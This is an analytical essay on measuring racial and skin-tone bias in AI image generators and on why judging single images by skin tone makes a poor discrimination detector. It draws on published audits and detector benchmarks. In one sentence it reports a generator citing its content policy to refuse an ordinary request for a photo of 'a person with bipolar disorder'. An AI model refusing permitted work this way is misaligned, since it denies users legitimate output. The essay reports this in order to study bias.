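Face detection can bias an audit before the classifier labels anything. If the detection software misses 5% of lighter faces and 30% of darker ones, darker faces that make up 30% of all faces in the images will make up only 24% of those detected. The correction for labelling errors cannot account for the missing faces, because *s* and *f* describe only the detected ones.

Face detectors have historically done worse on dark skin. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019) tested commercial services on generated faces and found that the faces they missed had darker skin. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), the average error on distorted images was 8.5% for lighter-skinned people and 9.7% for darker-skinned people. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found significantly more errors on darker-skinned people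 for every detector it tested. A difference of about one point would hardly matter to an audit, since it would turn a true 30% share of darker-skinned faces into a measured 29.7%. The risk of a misleading result is greater when one prompt produces far more hidden or shadowed faces than another.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight generators, used 1,000 faces for each generator and each of seven emotion conditions, and replaced every image in which the software found no face. Fear had the highest rejection rates because several generators often drew people covering their faces with their hands. The software also rejected cartoons. Replacing the images kept the totals equal, but the new images came only from the kinds of picture in which the software can detect a face. The audit does publish its rejection rates for each generator and emotion.

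Readers can use these rates to calculate how much the missing images could change the result. Suppose an audit discards 12.5% of a prompt's images, each showing one person, and 30% of the remaining people have darker skin. If everyone in the discarded images had lighter skin, the share for all images would be 26%. If everyone in them had darker skin, it would be 39%. This uncertainty is too large to establish a five-point difference between two prompts, but a 20-point difference could still hold if few images are missing.

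### What an audit has to publish

Readers can correct a skin-tone score only if the audit publishes the following for each prompt, or for each group of prompts that it compares:

- the number of images generated, and how many the auditor discarded or replaced and why
- the number of faces with each label
- a confusion matrix comparing the classifier with human raters on images from the audit itself, in counts and not only percentages
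- how the auditor chose the images for the human raters.

Reporting error rates as counts lets readers calculate how uncertain the rates are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses an AI judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, reports that the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The first count implies that the judge probably recognises between 77% and 93% of similar pairs. The paper also states that it applies these rates to pairs of human reviews without having tested the judge on such pairs. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on AI-designed drugs, recommends resampling the hand-labelled cases along with the rest of the data when calculating the final interval, and warns that the interval may be too wide to be useful.

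A sample that seems sensible can give the wrong error rates. In the example with 10% darker faces, an auditor might ask people to check 100 images that the classifier labelled lighter and 100 that it labelled darker. The estimated *s* would then be 0.96 instead of 0.85, and the estimated *f* would be 0.34 instead of 0.10. The auditor can correct this by weighting the two halves by how common each label is in the whole audit, but readers can make this correction only if they know how the auditor drew the sample.

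Precision, which Jin and colleagues report for their INFELM classifier, cannot replace these rates because it changes with the proportion of darker faces. In the same example, precision for the label "darker" falls from 89% when half of the faces are darker to 49% when only 10% are. At 49%, just over half of the faces labeled "darker" are light.

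## What skin tone leaves out

Even if a classifier labeled the skin tone of every generated face correctly, an auditor's counts could still be a poor measure of discrimination. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) separates a construct, the abstract quality researchers want to know about, from its operationalization, which is what they actually measure. One of its examples is software that chose patients for extra medical care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had often cost less than White patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and recording the costs more accurately would not have helped.

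A skin-tone audit uses a figure such as the share of darker faces to measure discrimination. Jacobs and Wallach use the term "content validity" for how fully a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Skin tone captures only part of discrimination, since viewers also notice people's activities, clothing and other facial features.

### Identical skin tones, opposite meanings

Skin-tone classification does not capture the roles people have in an image. A perfect classifier would give the same result, one light face and one dark face, whether a dark-skinned doctor is examining a light-skinned patient or the roles are reversed. If a generator made the doctor light-skinned and the patient dark-skinned in all of 100 images, an auditor would count 100 light faces and 100 dark ones and conclude that the images were perfectly balanced.

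Arsenii Alenichev and colleagues used Midjourney 5.1, an image generator from May 2023, to try to reverse the familiar image of white people rescuing suffering Africans, according to Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford. Michigan Public (2023) reports that only one image from the experiment showed a Black figure tending to a white child, and that it came from a prompt for traditional African healers, not doctors. The child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces, which Alenichev considers a caricature of African dress. So even the image with the requested skin tones was a stereotype. Newer generators may follow such prompts better, but counting skin tones could not show whether they do.

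In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) use the term "composition bias" for cases where a generator puts certain people in certain roles whatever the prompt says. In their example, which concerns age and gender, a prompt for a boy feeding a woman tends to produce a woman feeding a boy.

An auditor can detect composition bias by recording each person's role along with their skin tone. In the hospital example, the record would show that all the doctors and none of the patients have light skin. But a person or software has to decide who the doctor is, which adds another source of error. Most skin-tone audits avoid this problem by requesting images of one person at a time. Such images still reveal some differences in status. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, which covers anaesthesia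 and intensive-care staff, found that light-skinned men predominated in nearly every role and that the images were most uniform for senior leaders. However, single-person images cannot show who helps whom.

### Clothing, setting and caricature

*The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) reports an image that the same version of Midjourney generated from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". The doctor supervising the children in the image was an elephant. A skin-tone classifier would label the children and ignore the elephant, so the most demeaning part of the picture would not affect the score.

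Clothing can also change the meaning of a portrait while the skin stays the same. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated woman when journalists asked them to. Gemini refused at first, but removed it when the journalists asked for the woman to look more "western". Gemini's edit is better evidence of a stereotype because ChatGPT and Grok were following an explicit instruction, although the earlier request may have influenced Gemini. A skin-tone classifier could give the woman's face the same label before and after each edit.

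### Race in the rest of the face

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 10,000 images for each of several words, including "terrorist". Their software classified the largest share of the "terrorists" as Middle Eastern and none as White. Many of these faces would probably fall in the middle of a skin-tone scale, along with those of many Latin Americans, South Asians and tanned Europeans. The average tone would not reveal which group the generator associates with terrorism.

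AlDahoul and colleagues examined a sample of generated images of Middle Eastern men and found that all of the men had brown skin and beards. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men the generator produced also wore traditional clothes. An auditor who recorded only skin tone could do so accurately and still miss the stereotyped beards and clothes.

A set of images can cover nearly the whole range of skin tones from light to dark but include few Asian people, as the studio portraits measured by Thong's team suggested. The software classified 47% of the Stable Diffusion XL images for "a photo of a person" as White and 33% as Black, but only 3% as Asian and 5% as Indian.

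### BiasPainter's step from grey to race

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *New Job, New Gender?*, treat a large enough change in skin tone as a change of race. Their tool, BiasPainter, has an image generator edit a photograph of a person to match a prompt such as "a person who is a lawyer". The 54 starting photographs are divided equally among White, Black and East Asian people. The 228 prompts name professions, personality traits, objects and activities that have nothing to do with race, so the person's race should stay the same.

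BiasPainter averages the grey level of the skin before and after the edit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and calculates

race score = (grey level after − grey level before) / 20

The White and Black people in the starting photographs differed by 30 grey levels on average. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 20, so that a score of +1 or −1 would indicate "a clear change in race".

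Comparing each face with a starting photograph provides a reference for what the generated face should look like, which most audits lack. But a change in grey level is weak evidence of a change in race. If a White person's skin has a grey level of 150 and the edit makes the picture 15% brighter, the grey level rises to 172.5 and the score is 1.1, although the person is the same. An edit that gave a White person East Asian features without changing the grey level would score zero. A third of the starting photographs show East Asian people, but the researchers used only the photographs of White and Black people to calculate the typical difference in grey level between two races.

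Some of the published scores are too large to come from typical differences between races. If a generator turned every Black person into a White person with a skin tone that is average for this collection, the score would be 30 / 20 = 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 1.75 for "clumsy". The editing model InstructPix2Pix scored −2.18 for "bartender", meaning the skin became about 44 grey levels darker. Changes in lighting or style, or unusually pale or dark skin, must account for at least part of these scores.

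Wang and colleagues checked the tool against five annotators and report an accuracy of 90.8% across age, gender and race. For race, however, the annotators judged only whether the second person's skin was lighter, darker or not significantly different, not whether the person's race had changed. The researchers also used only clear cases. Half of the pairs had scores above 1 or below −1, and the other half had scores between −0.2 and 0.2.

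The test therefore supports BiasPainter as a detector of large changes in skin tone, but it does not test the inference from skin tone to race. The results would be nearly as important without that inference. InstructPix2Pix made skin lighter for "CEO" (+1.20) and darker for "taxi driver" (−1.62), which would matter as possible colorism even if nobody's race had changed.

### Race and skin tone in the same audit

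Mucher and colleagues measured race and skin tone separately, so their audit shows how far the two measures can differ. They tested Flux Schnell, Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with 150 prompts, one for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. Each model generated 100 images per prompt, for a total of 45,000. The prompts also asked for a neutral expression and a clean background, in the style of an ID photo. The researchers chose occupations, places and surnames because US courts and agencies already accept them as indirect evidence of racial discrimination, and because the census provides racial shares for comparison.

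Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, classified each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Its agreement with the two human raters averaged a kappa of 0.715, slightly below the 0.786 between the raters.

The Hispanic category was less reliable, with 59% of its disagreements involving the White category and 33% the Asian category. Gemini tended to label people as Hispanic when the human raters saw them as White, which may partly explain why Imagen appeared to draw too many Hispanic people for the place prompts.

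The table compares the generators. Distance from the census is the total variation distance between the racial shares in the images and those in the census, averaged over the prompts. Similarity measures how alike a generator's images are when compared as whole pictures, with a maximum of 1.

| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the census | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
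| Mean L* of faces classified as Black | 48.0 | 50.1 | 31.5 |
| Similarity of whole images | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.614 |

Of the three models, Stable Diffusion had the widest range of skin tones, but its racial mix was furthest from the US census. It drew too few White and Hispanic people, and too many Asian people for some prompts, such as "a CEO" and "an actor". An auditor who measured only skin tone would probably rank it as the most diverse, while one who compared only race with the census would rank it last. Perfect labels would not resolve this conflict, because the two auditors are measuring different things. The result also depends on the comparison population, and Mucher and colleagues note that a worldwide comparison would suit Stable Diffusion better. Despite its range of skin tones, Stable Diffusion also produced the most similar images overall.

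A count of Black people would miss the gap in lightness between the generators. Some of that gap could come from lighting, since an L* of 50.1 corresponds to about 2.7 times as much light as an L* of 31.5. Asking for ID photos should reduce differences in lighting, but it does not guarantee the same lighting from all three generators.

The count of Black people also matters, because Imagen generated very few. Gemini classified only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images, about 1%, as showing a Black person. Whenever the census share of Black people for a prompt was above 5%, the share in Imagen's images was lower. The gap was largest for places and surnames with a Black share above 40%. A skin-tone audit would detect some of this gap, since there would be fewer dark faces, but it could not show which people were missing.

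A count of skin tones misses refused requests because they produce no face to classify. Smith and colleagues describe a generator that cited its content policy when it refused a request for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder". A count can also miss poor rendering. The survey mentions images of people with white torsos and Black limbs, and an audit that measures only the face would record one ordinary skin tone for each person.

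### How much the faces resemble each other

A generator can draw enough people from a group and still give them all nearly the same face. To measure this, Mucher's team used software that converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar faces get similar lists. For two lists *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Two Stable Diffusion portraits, one for "a person from Oakland" and one for "a person from Queens", had a similarity of 0.838, even though the prompts named places on opposite sides of the United States.

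The researchers then calculated a homogeneity gap for each group, which is the average similarity within the group minus its average similarity to everyone else. In all three generators, images classified as Black resembled each other more than images of any other racial group did. In Flux, which drew the most varied faces overall, the gap for Black faces was 0.110. Some surnames had larger gaps, such as 0.239 for "Nguyen" and 0.237 for "Kim" in Imagen. Those faces could have ordinary skin tones, so an auditor who counted tones would have no reason to suspect a problem.

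Darker faces also resembled each other more than lighter faces did. In Flux, the average similarity was 0.342 for faces with an L* below 40 and 0.251 for those with an L* of 70 or more. The difference was larger in Imagen, but only 40 of its 15,000 images were in the darkest group. If many of those 40 came from the same few prompts, that may be why the faces were alike.

The comparison would be flawed even with thousands of dark faces, because most faces with an L* below 40 were classified as Black, while lighter bands can mix several racial groups. Suppose any two faces of the same race have a similarity of 0.4 and any two of different races 0.1. A band containing one race would score 0.4, and a band split equally between two races would score about 0.25. The first band would look more uniform even though faces vary equally within each race. Part of the difference between dark and medium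 faces may therefore come from how the researchers grouped them.

Comparing races directly avoids this problem, but the software that produces the embeddings may be worse at telling some groups' faces apart, which would make those groups look more uniform than they are. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that racial groups may also cluster because of shared physical features. Running the same calculation on photographs of real people would show how much similarity to expect without stereotyping by the generator.

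### Why measure skin tone at all

Race labels are not an obvious replacement for skin tone. Jacobs and Wallach call race an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in conflicting ways that vary between cultures and over time. They recommend asking people how they identify, and warn that inferring race from visible traits is likely to cause harm even if researchers do it carefully. Wilson and colleagues measure skin tone partly because they want to assess images without treating race as visible in a face, and they refuse to use skin tone as a proxy for race.

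Skin tone also matters in its own right, because people and software respond to it. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested whether vision-language models associate the people in images with good or bad personality traits. For more than 80% of the negative traits, the models were more likely on average to answer "yes" for people with Monk tones 8 to 10 than for people overall. For more than 65% of the positive traits, they were more likely to answer "yes" for people with tones 4 and 5. The models were judging images, not generating them. Many of the people with the darkest tones were also probably Black, so these figures alone cannot separate colorism from racism.

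Separating skin tone from race requires comparing skin tones within one race. Mucher and colleagues did this for faces classified as Black and found that prompts naming occupations tended to produce lighter skin than prompts naming places or surnames, most noticeably in Flux.

But this comparison depends on Gemini's race labels, so measuring skin tone did not remove the need to assign a race. If Gemini classifies some light-skinned Black people as Hispanic or White, the audit leaves out the people who matter most for studying colorism.

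Auditors can avoid guessing the race of generated faces by naming the group in the prompt, as Wilson and colleagues did when they asked Stable Diffusion for people who were Black or African American. Average skin lightness (L*) for this prompt fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL, while the control prompt, which named no group, stayed at about 58. The researchers reasonably conclude that the newer model associates Black people more strongly with dark skin. Race labels would not have revealed this change, since everyone in both sets could have been labelled Black.

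Skin tone can be ambiguous evidence even when the group is named. Wilson and colleagues report that versions 2.1 and XL gave multiracial people dark skin, with an average L* of 60 or below. They interpret this as hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. But the control faces also averaged below 60 in both versions, so that threshold does not distinguish the multiracial faces from the controls. Even a clear difference in skin tone would not establish which race viewers saw in the faces, and researchers would have to ask them to find out.

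Jacobs and Wallach argue that the validity of a measure also depends on what happens when people use it. If developers adjust a generator until its skin tones match a target, it could meet the target by recolouring the same few faces, or by drawing more dark-skinned patients for the same light-skinned doctors. Either change would improve the score without removing the stereotypes.

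## Judging a single image by its skin tone

An audit describes a generator using hundreds or thousands of images, while a safety detector classifies one image at a time, and someone usually acts on the result. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service suggests filtering out flagged content, sending it to a person for review, or taking action against the account that submitted it. Researchers also use detectors to count how many of a generator's images are harmful.

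Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, used CASCo to detect discrimination and counted faces with darker skin tones as unsafe. CASCo matched human ratings exactly for only 5.2% of the portraits in Rejón's test, but counting darker faces as unsafe would fail to detect discrimination even if every skin-tone label were correct.

### What the rule flags and what it passes

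Discrimination is unequal treatment, so recognising it requires comparing images. A portrait of a dark-skinned judge does not show how often the generator gives judges light skin, or what skin tone it gives thieves. The rule marks the portrait as unsafe however dignified the judge looks, and would do the same for a racist caricature with the same skin tone.

A rule that judges an image by its skin tone misses demeaning images of people with light skin. For *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) collected 30 hateful pictures of people from Wikimedia Commons to test detectors. Eighteen target Asian or Jewish people. The rule would miss any of these that show fairly light skin, as many probably do.

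Sometimes light skin is the stereotype. In an example from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four generators all drew a white couple when asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor wedding. The rule would pass all four images but flag a generator that drew a Black couple.

A developer could therefore reduce the number of "unsafe" images to zero by drawing only light-skinned people. Diversity scores reward the opposite. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, a benchmark for image generators, measure unevenness by subtracting entropy, on its scale from 0 to 1, from 1. Equal shares therefore score 0 and a single group scores 1. Li and colleagues apply this to gender, age and race, but it works just as well for two skin-tone groups:

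| Darker faces drawn | Images the rule flags | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first generator is the safest under the rule, even though it has the worst diversity score. The same conflict would arise with real products. DALL-E 3 drew almost nobody with dark skin. GPT-4o improved on this, but under the rule its improvement would count as a new safety problem in one portrait out of eight.

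### Precision with perfect labels

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images of one person each, and careful reviewers agree that 20 are discriminatory, for example because they are demeaning caricatures. The person has darker skin in 12 of those 20 images and in 294 of the other 980. Suppose also that the classifier labels every skin tone correctly.

| | Darker skin (flagged) | Lighter skin (passed) | Total |
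|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not discriminatory | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

The rule's precision is 12 / 306 = 3.9%. Its recall, the share of discriminatory images that it flags, is 12 / 20 = 60%.

A moderator would have to check about 25 flagged images to find one discriminatory one. The label does better than chance, since flagging 306 images at random would give a precision of only 2% and a recall of only 31%. But it classifies only about 70% of the images correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 98% correctly.

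All 294 false alarms show people with darker skin. If a company used the rule as a filter, its users would see only the remaining 694 images, in which everyone has lighter skin. The filter would remove 12 discriminatory images and create the kind of under-representation that audits look for.

If half of the images in a collection were discriminatory, the same rates would give a precision of 67%, and a researcher might think the rule was usable.

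### A derogatory prompt needs a control

The best defence of the rule is that nobody has to apply it to arbitrary images. If a prompt is derogatory and contains no description of appearance, an increase in darker faces is evidence that the generator associates dark skin with the insult. Ding and colleagues' composite portraits show this pattern, with a Monk tone of 8 for "drug dealer", 6 for "banker" and 5 for "doctor".

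This is a good argument, but measuring a rise requires a baseline. Suppose 60 of 100 images for a derogatory prompt show darker skin. If a control prompt with "person" in place of the derogatory word also gives 60 of 100, the word made no difference. If the control gives only 20, the word has probably tripled the rate, and the gap is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Under the rule, 60 images count as unsafe in both cases, because the rule doesn't use the control prompt.

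Even with the control, the evidence is about the generator, not any particular image. At the control rate, about 20 of the 100 people would have had darker skin without the derogatory word. So perhaps a third of the 60 flagged images show darker skin for reasons unrelated to the stereotype, and no detector could identify which ones.

One darker face is weak evidence that a generator stereotypes. If a stereotyping generator draws darker skin 60% of the time and an unbiased one 20%, the stereotyping generator is three times as likely to produce a darker face and half as likely to produce a lighter one (40% against 80%). Ten images with six darker faces are much stronger evidence, because that result would be 3⁶ × (½)⁴ ≈ 46 times as likely under stereotyping. The auditor must already know the control rate to calculate any of this.

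The choice of control can change the size of the effect. In Ding and colleagues' results, the drug dealer is three tones darker than the doctor but only one tone darker than the astronaut, the cab driver and the member of the "elite", all at tone 7. The safest control repeats the prompt with only the derogatory word changed. Wilson and colleagues used roughly this kind of control. Without it, the darker skin of stigmatised people in Stable Diffusion XL would have looked like an effect of stigma.

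### Paired prompts

Dai and colleagues included a control in every test. They took stereotypes from two collections used to test language models and turned each into three prompts for the same scene. One set consists of "A person sprinting on a track field", the same sentence with "Black person" (the stereotype), and the same sentence with "White person" (the opposite). This stereotype is flattering, so a detector that checks only derogatory prompts would miss it.

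The generator produces three images per prompt. A vision-language model then classifies each image by which of the two descriptions it fits better, or as fitting neither. The model receives the descriptions in random order, and the question does not indicate which prompt produced the image.

The generator Qwen-Image produced the stereotype in 52% of images from the neutral prompts and the opposite in 5%. These figures don't describe prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept only the 1,831 whose neutral images leaned towards the stereotype. The lean was not just chance. When they generated new images for 300 kept scenes and 300 rejected ones, 61% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9% of the rejected ones.

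The other two prompts test whether users can override the default. When all three neutral images showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the images meant to show the opposite. When prompted for "a woman mover", it drew a man in every sampled image. A user who asks for a dark-skinned doctor and gets a light-skinned one has a valid complaint, but the image would pass the skin-tone rule.

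The result depends somewhat on the judge. GPT-5.4 found the stereotype in 37% of the neutral images, compared with 52% for the other judge, mainly because GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often. The two judges chose opposite descriptions for less than 1% of the images, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size.

Some stereotypes are also hard to see. For disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, both judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral images. Dai and colleagues sensibly warn that a low rate of stereotypes in these categories does not show that the generator avoids stereotyping.

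### Tests of whole sets

Paired prompts find associations that researchers thought of in advance. An auditor can also generate many images from neutral prompts and check who appears in them. Li and colleagues did this with 236 prompts about traits, appearance, activities and illnesses, and sorted the people in the images into five racial groups. Their unevenness score ranged from 0.204 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 0.833 for PixArt-α. For a single set of images, a score of 0.833 would mean that about 95% of the people belonged to one group, if the other four groups shared the rest equally.

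When the target is equal shares, this score ignores the direction of a deviation, because entropy is the same whichever group dominates. Li and colleagues say the score does account for direction, which is part of why they prefer it to ordinary distance measures.

The labels are another weakness. Li and colleagues trained a vision-language model, ImageGuard, to label race, age and gender. On images from HunyuanDiT, a generator whose images were not used in training, ImageGuard's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.841 for gender but only 0.318 for race. HunyuanDiT draws mostly one racial group, which tends to lower kappa, so the race labels may be better than this suggests. Still, labels with such low agreement are a poor basis for ranking generators whose scores are close.

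Tests of whole sets can reveal differences within a group too. Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast gave people classified as Asian or Hispanic lighter skin than Flux Schnell or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo did, which no single portrait could have shown. Developers can use such tests to find out that a generator needs fixing, but not to decide whether to show a user the image it has just made.

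### Human review

People can judge a single image by its meaning, especially if they know what the user asked for. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters see the request next to the image. They rate how harmful or offensive they find the image on a five-point scale, estimate how others would rate it, and choose reasons. Seeing the request lets them tell whether the user asked for a dark-skinned prisoner or the generator supplied the skin tone.

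One of the reasons covers stereotypes, hate and inaccurate representation of a group. It includes most of what a skin-tone detector misses in a single image, but combining them makes the answers hard to interpret, because a caricature and a historically inaccurate uniform could end up in the same category.

Reviewers often agree about blatant hate. Chu and colleagues had image generators redraw hateful scenes with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu dolls in place of people. Two annotators judged each of about 13,000 images and agreed on 96.0% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.562 because nearly all the images were hateful. Most disagreements were about ambiguous details such as clothing or colour, and the annotators rarely disagreed about a noose or a slave market. They had also seen the version of each scene with people, so the figures don't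 show how well they would have recognised the hate from the redrawn images alone.

People agree much less on subtler judgements. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of generated images and chose which image in each pair gave stronger evidence of a particular value, or said the two were about the same. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 54% of the time (kappa 0.30). A company that asks one moderator whether an image is "more stereotyped" than another is likely to get that moderator's opinion.

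### Judges that compare images

In the same test, three vision-language models agreed with each other more than with people. Their kappa with each other was 0.55, but with the human majority it was 0.30 for the best model and 0.12 to 0.14 for the other two. The human majority rated the two images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the models' majority did so in only five. When people did prefer one image, the models chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases, so much of the disagreement came from the models picking one image when people rated the two about the same.

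An auditor can avoid part of this problem by asking whether a stereotype is present rather than which image shows it more strongly. When the system in *Whose Values Are Generated?* judged whether values were present, its agreement with human reviewers had a kappa of 0.65.

The order of the images can also affect a model's answer. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked vision-language models to choose the best of several images for 300 prompts about particular cultures. A 4-billion-parameter model picked the first image in 49% of cases, against 28% expected by chance, and changed its choice for 60% of the prompts when Seo reordered the images. A model twice as large had almost no such bias. Anyone using a model to compare a derogatory prompt with its control should therefore show each pair in both orders.

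### Judges with a written policy

A company can also give a vision-language model a written policy and ask whether an image breaks it. A policy on discrimination could prohibit racist caricatures except in a history lesson, and state that skin tone alone is never a reason to block a portrait. CASCo cannot use such a policy because it takes only an image and returns colours and labels.

What counts as unsafe depends greatly on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to the same images, and the share that people labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such changes by pairing 265 images with different policies. Almost every image was acceptable under one policy and prohibited under another. People were right 89.0% of the time, compared with 74.2%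 for Gemini 3 Flash and 67.8% for GPT-5.4. The test's seven categories did not include hate or discrimination, so the models' accuracy on those could be higher or lower.

Benchmarks that report hate separately show it is one of the hardest categories to detect. They usually give an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is 1 for a perfect detector. The skin-tone rule in the example with 1,000 images has an F1 of 0.07. ImageGuard's results come from Li and colleagues' own test images. Piao and colleagues report the other results, which are for images from *UnsafeBench* (2024) and include those of their own detector, SafeGuard-VL.

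| Detector | Hate, F1 | Sexual content, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageGuard | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard | 0 | 0.45 |

Scores from the two collections aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common hateful images are. ImageGuard's test also required naming the exact category and used only about 500 images for all six kinds of toxic content. But every detector in the table did much worse on hate than on sexual content. ImageGuard's F1 for humiliation, a related category that includes bullying and public shaming, was even lower, at 0.47. A detector can recognise nudity largely from what is visible, but hate often depends on what a picture implies about a group.

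Weak detectors make it hard to interpret reports that a generator is safe. For each of 12 generators, ImageGuard classified at least 91% of the images for hateful prompts as safe. The generators may have produced little hateful content, or ImageGuard may have missed it. Li and colleagues also give two figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 97% in one table and 54% in another, without explaining the difference.

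High overall accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier detects discrimination. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.3% accuracy on a test whose 15 categories include alcohol and identity cards but not hate. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a moderation API agreed with people about whether images were safe in 89.2% of 400 generated examples, compared with 59.0% and 73.5% for two other classifiers. Yet when Chu and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Amazon's moderation APIs on their 30 hateful pictures of people, neither flagged any. OpenAI's guide advises developers to check which categories apply to images, so its API may not screen images for hate.

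Large general-purpose models are now much better at detecting blatant hate. Chu and colleagues gave them a written definition of hateful content and measured recall on the 30 pictures of people, then on 4,370 generated images with animals or dolls in place of people.

| Detector | Recall, people | Recall, animals and dolls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 67.7% |
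| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 42.5% |
| Q16 | 80% | 57.0% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 28.0% |

The two collections contain partly different scenes, so the drop is not due only to the animals. But GPT-5.5 also found only 76.6% of the images that generators made by editing the original 30. A skin-tone classifier would have even less evidence to use, because a cat has no human skin to measure.

Gemini's recall rose from 67% to 81%, on a test set that also included harmless images, when Chu and colleagues gave the models more detailed instructions that described how hate can appear and told them to imagine people in place of the animals. Splitting the task into three steps worked better. One model described the scene, a second rewrote the description with people in it, and a third judged the result. Together they found 92.7% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. A small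 model that the researchers trained specifically for the task found 97.2% of the hateful images.

The trained model has the higher F1 (0.979 against 0.962), but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the harmless images. This error rate matters when discrimination is rare, because most of the images are then harmless. The table applies each detector's rates to the example in which 20 of 1,000 images are discriminatory.

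| Detector | Recall | False alarms among harmless images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-tone rule, perfect labels | 60% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Small trained model | 97.2% | about 1.3% | about 60% |
| Describe, rewrite, judge | 92.7% | 0.08% | about 96% |

Both methods would probably do worse in practice. Chu and colleagues chose scenes that both reviewers found clearly hateful, and their harmless images showed everyday, positive or neutral scenes. Those are easier to tell apart from hate than a museum display about racist propaganda.
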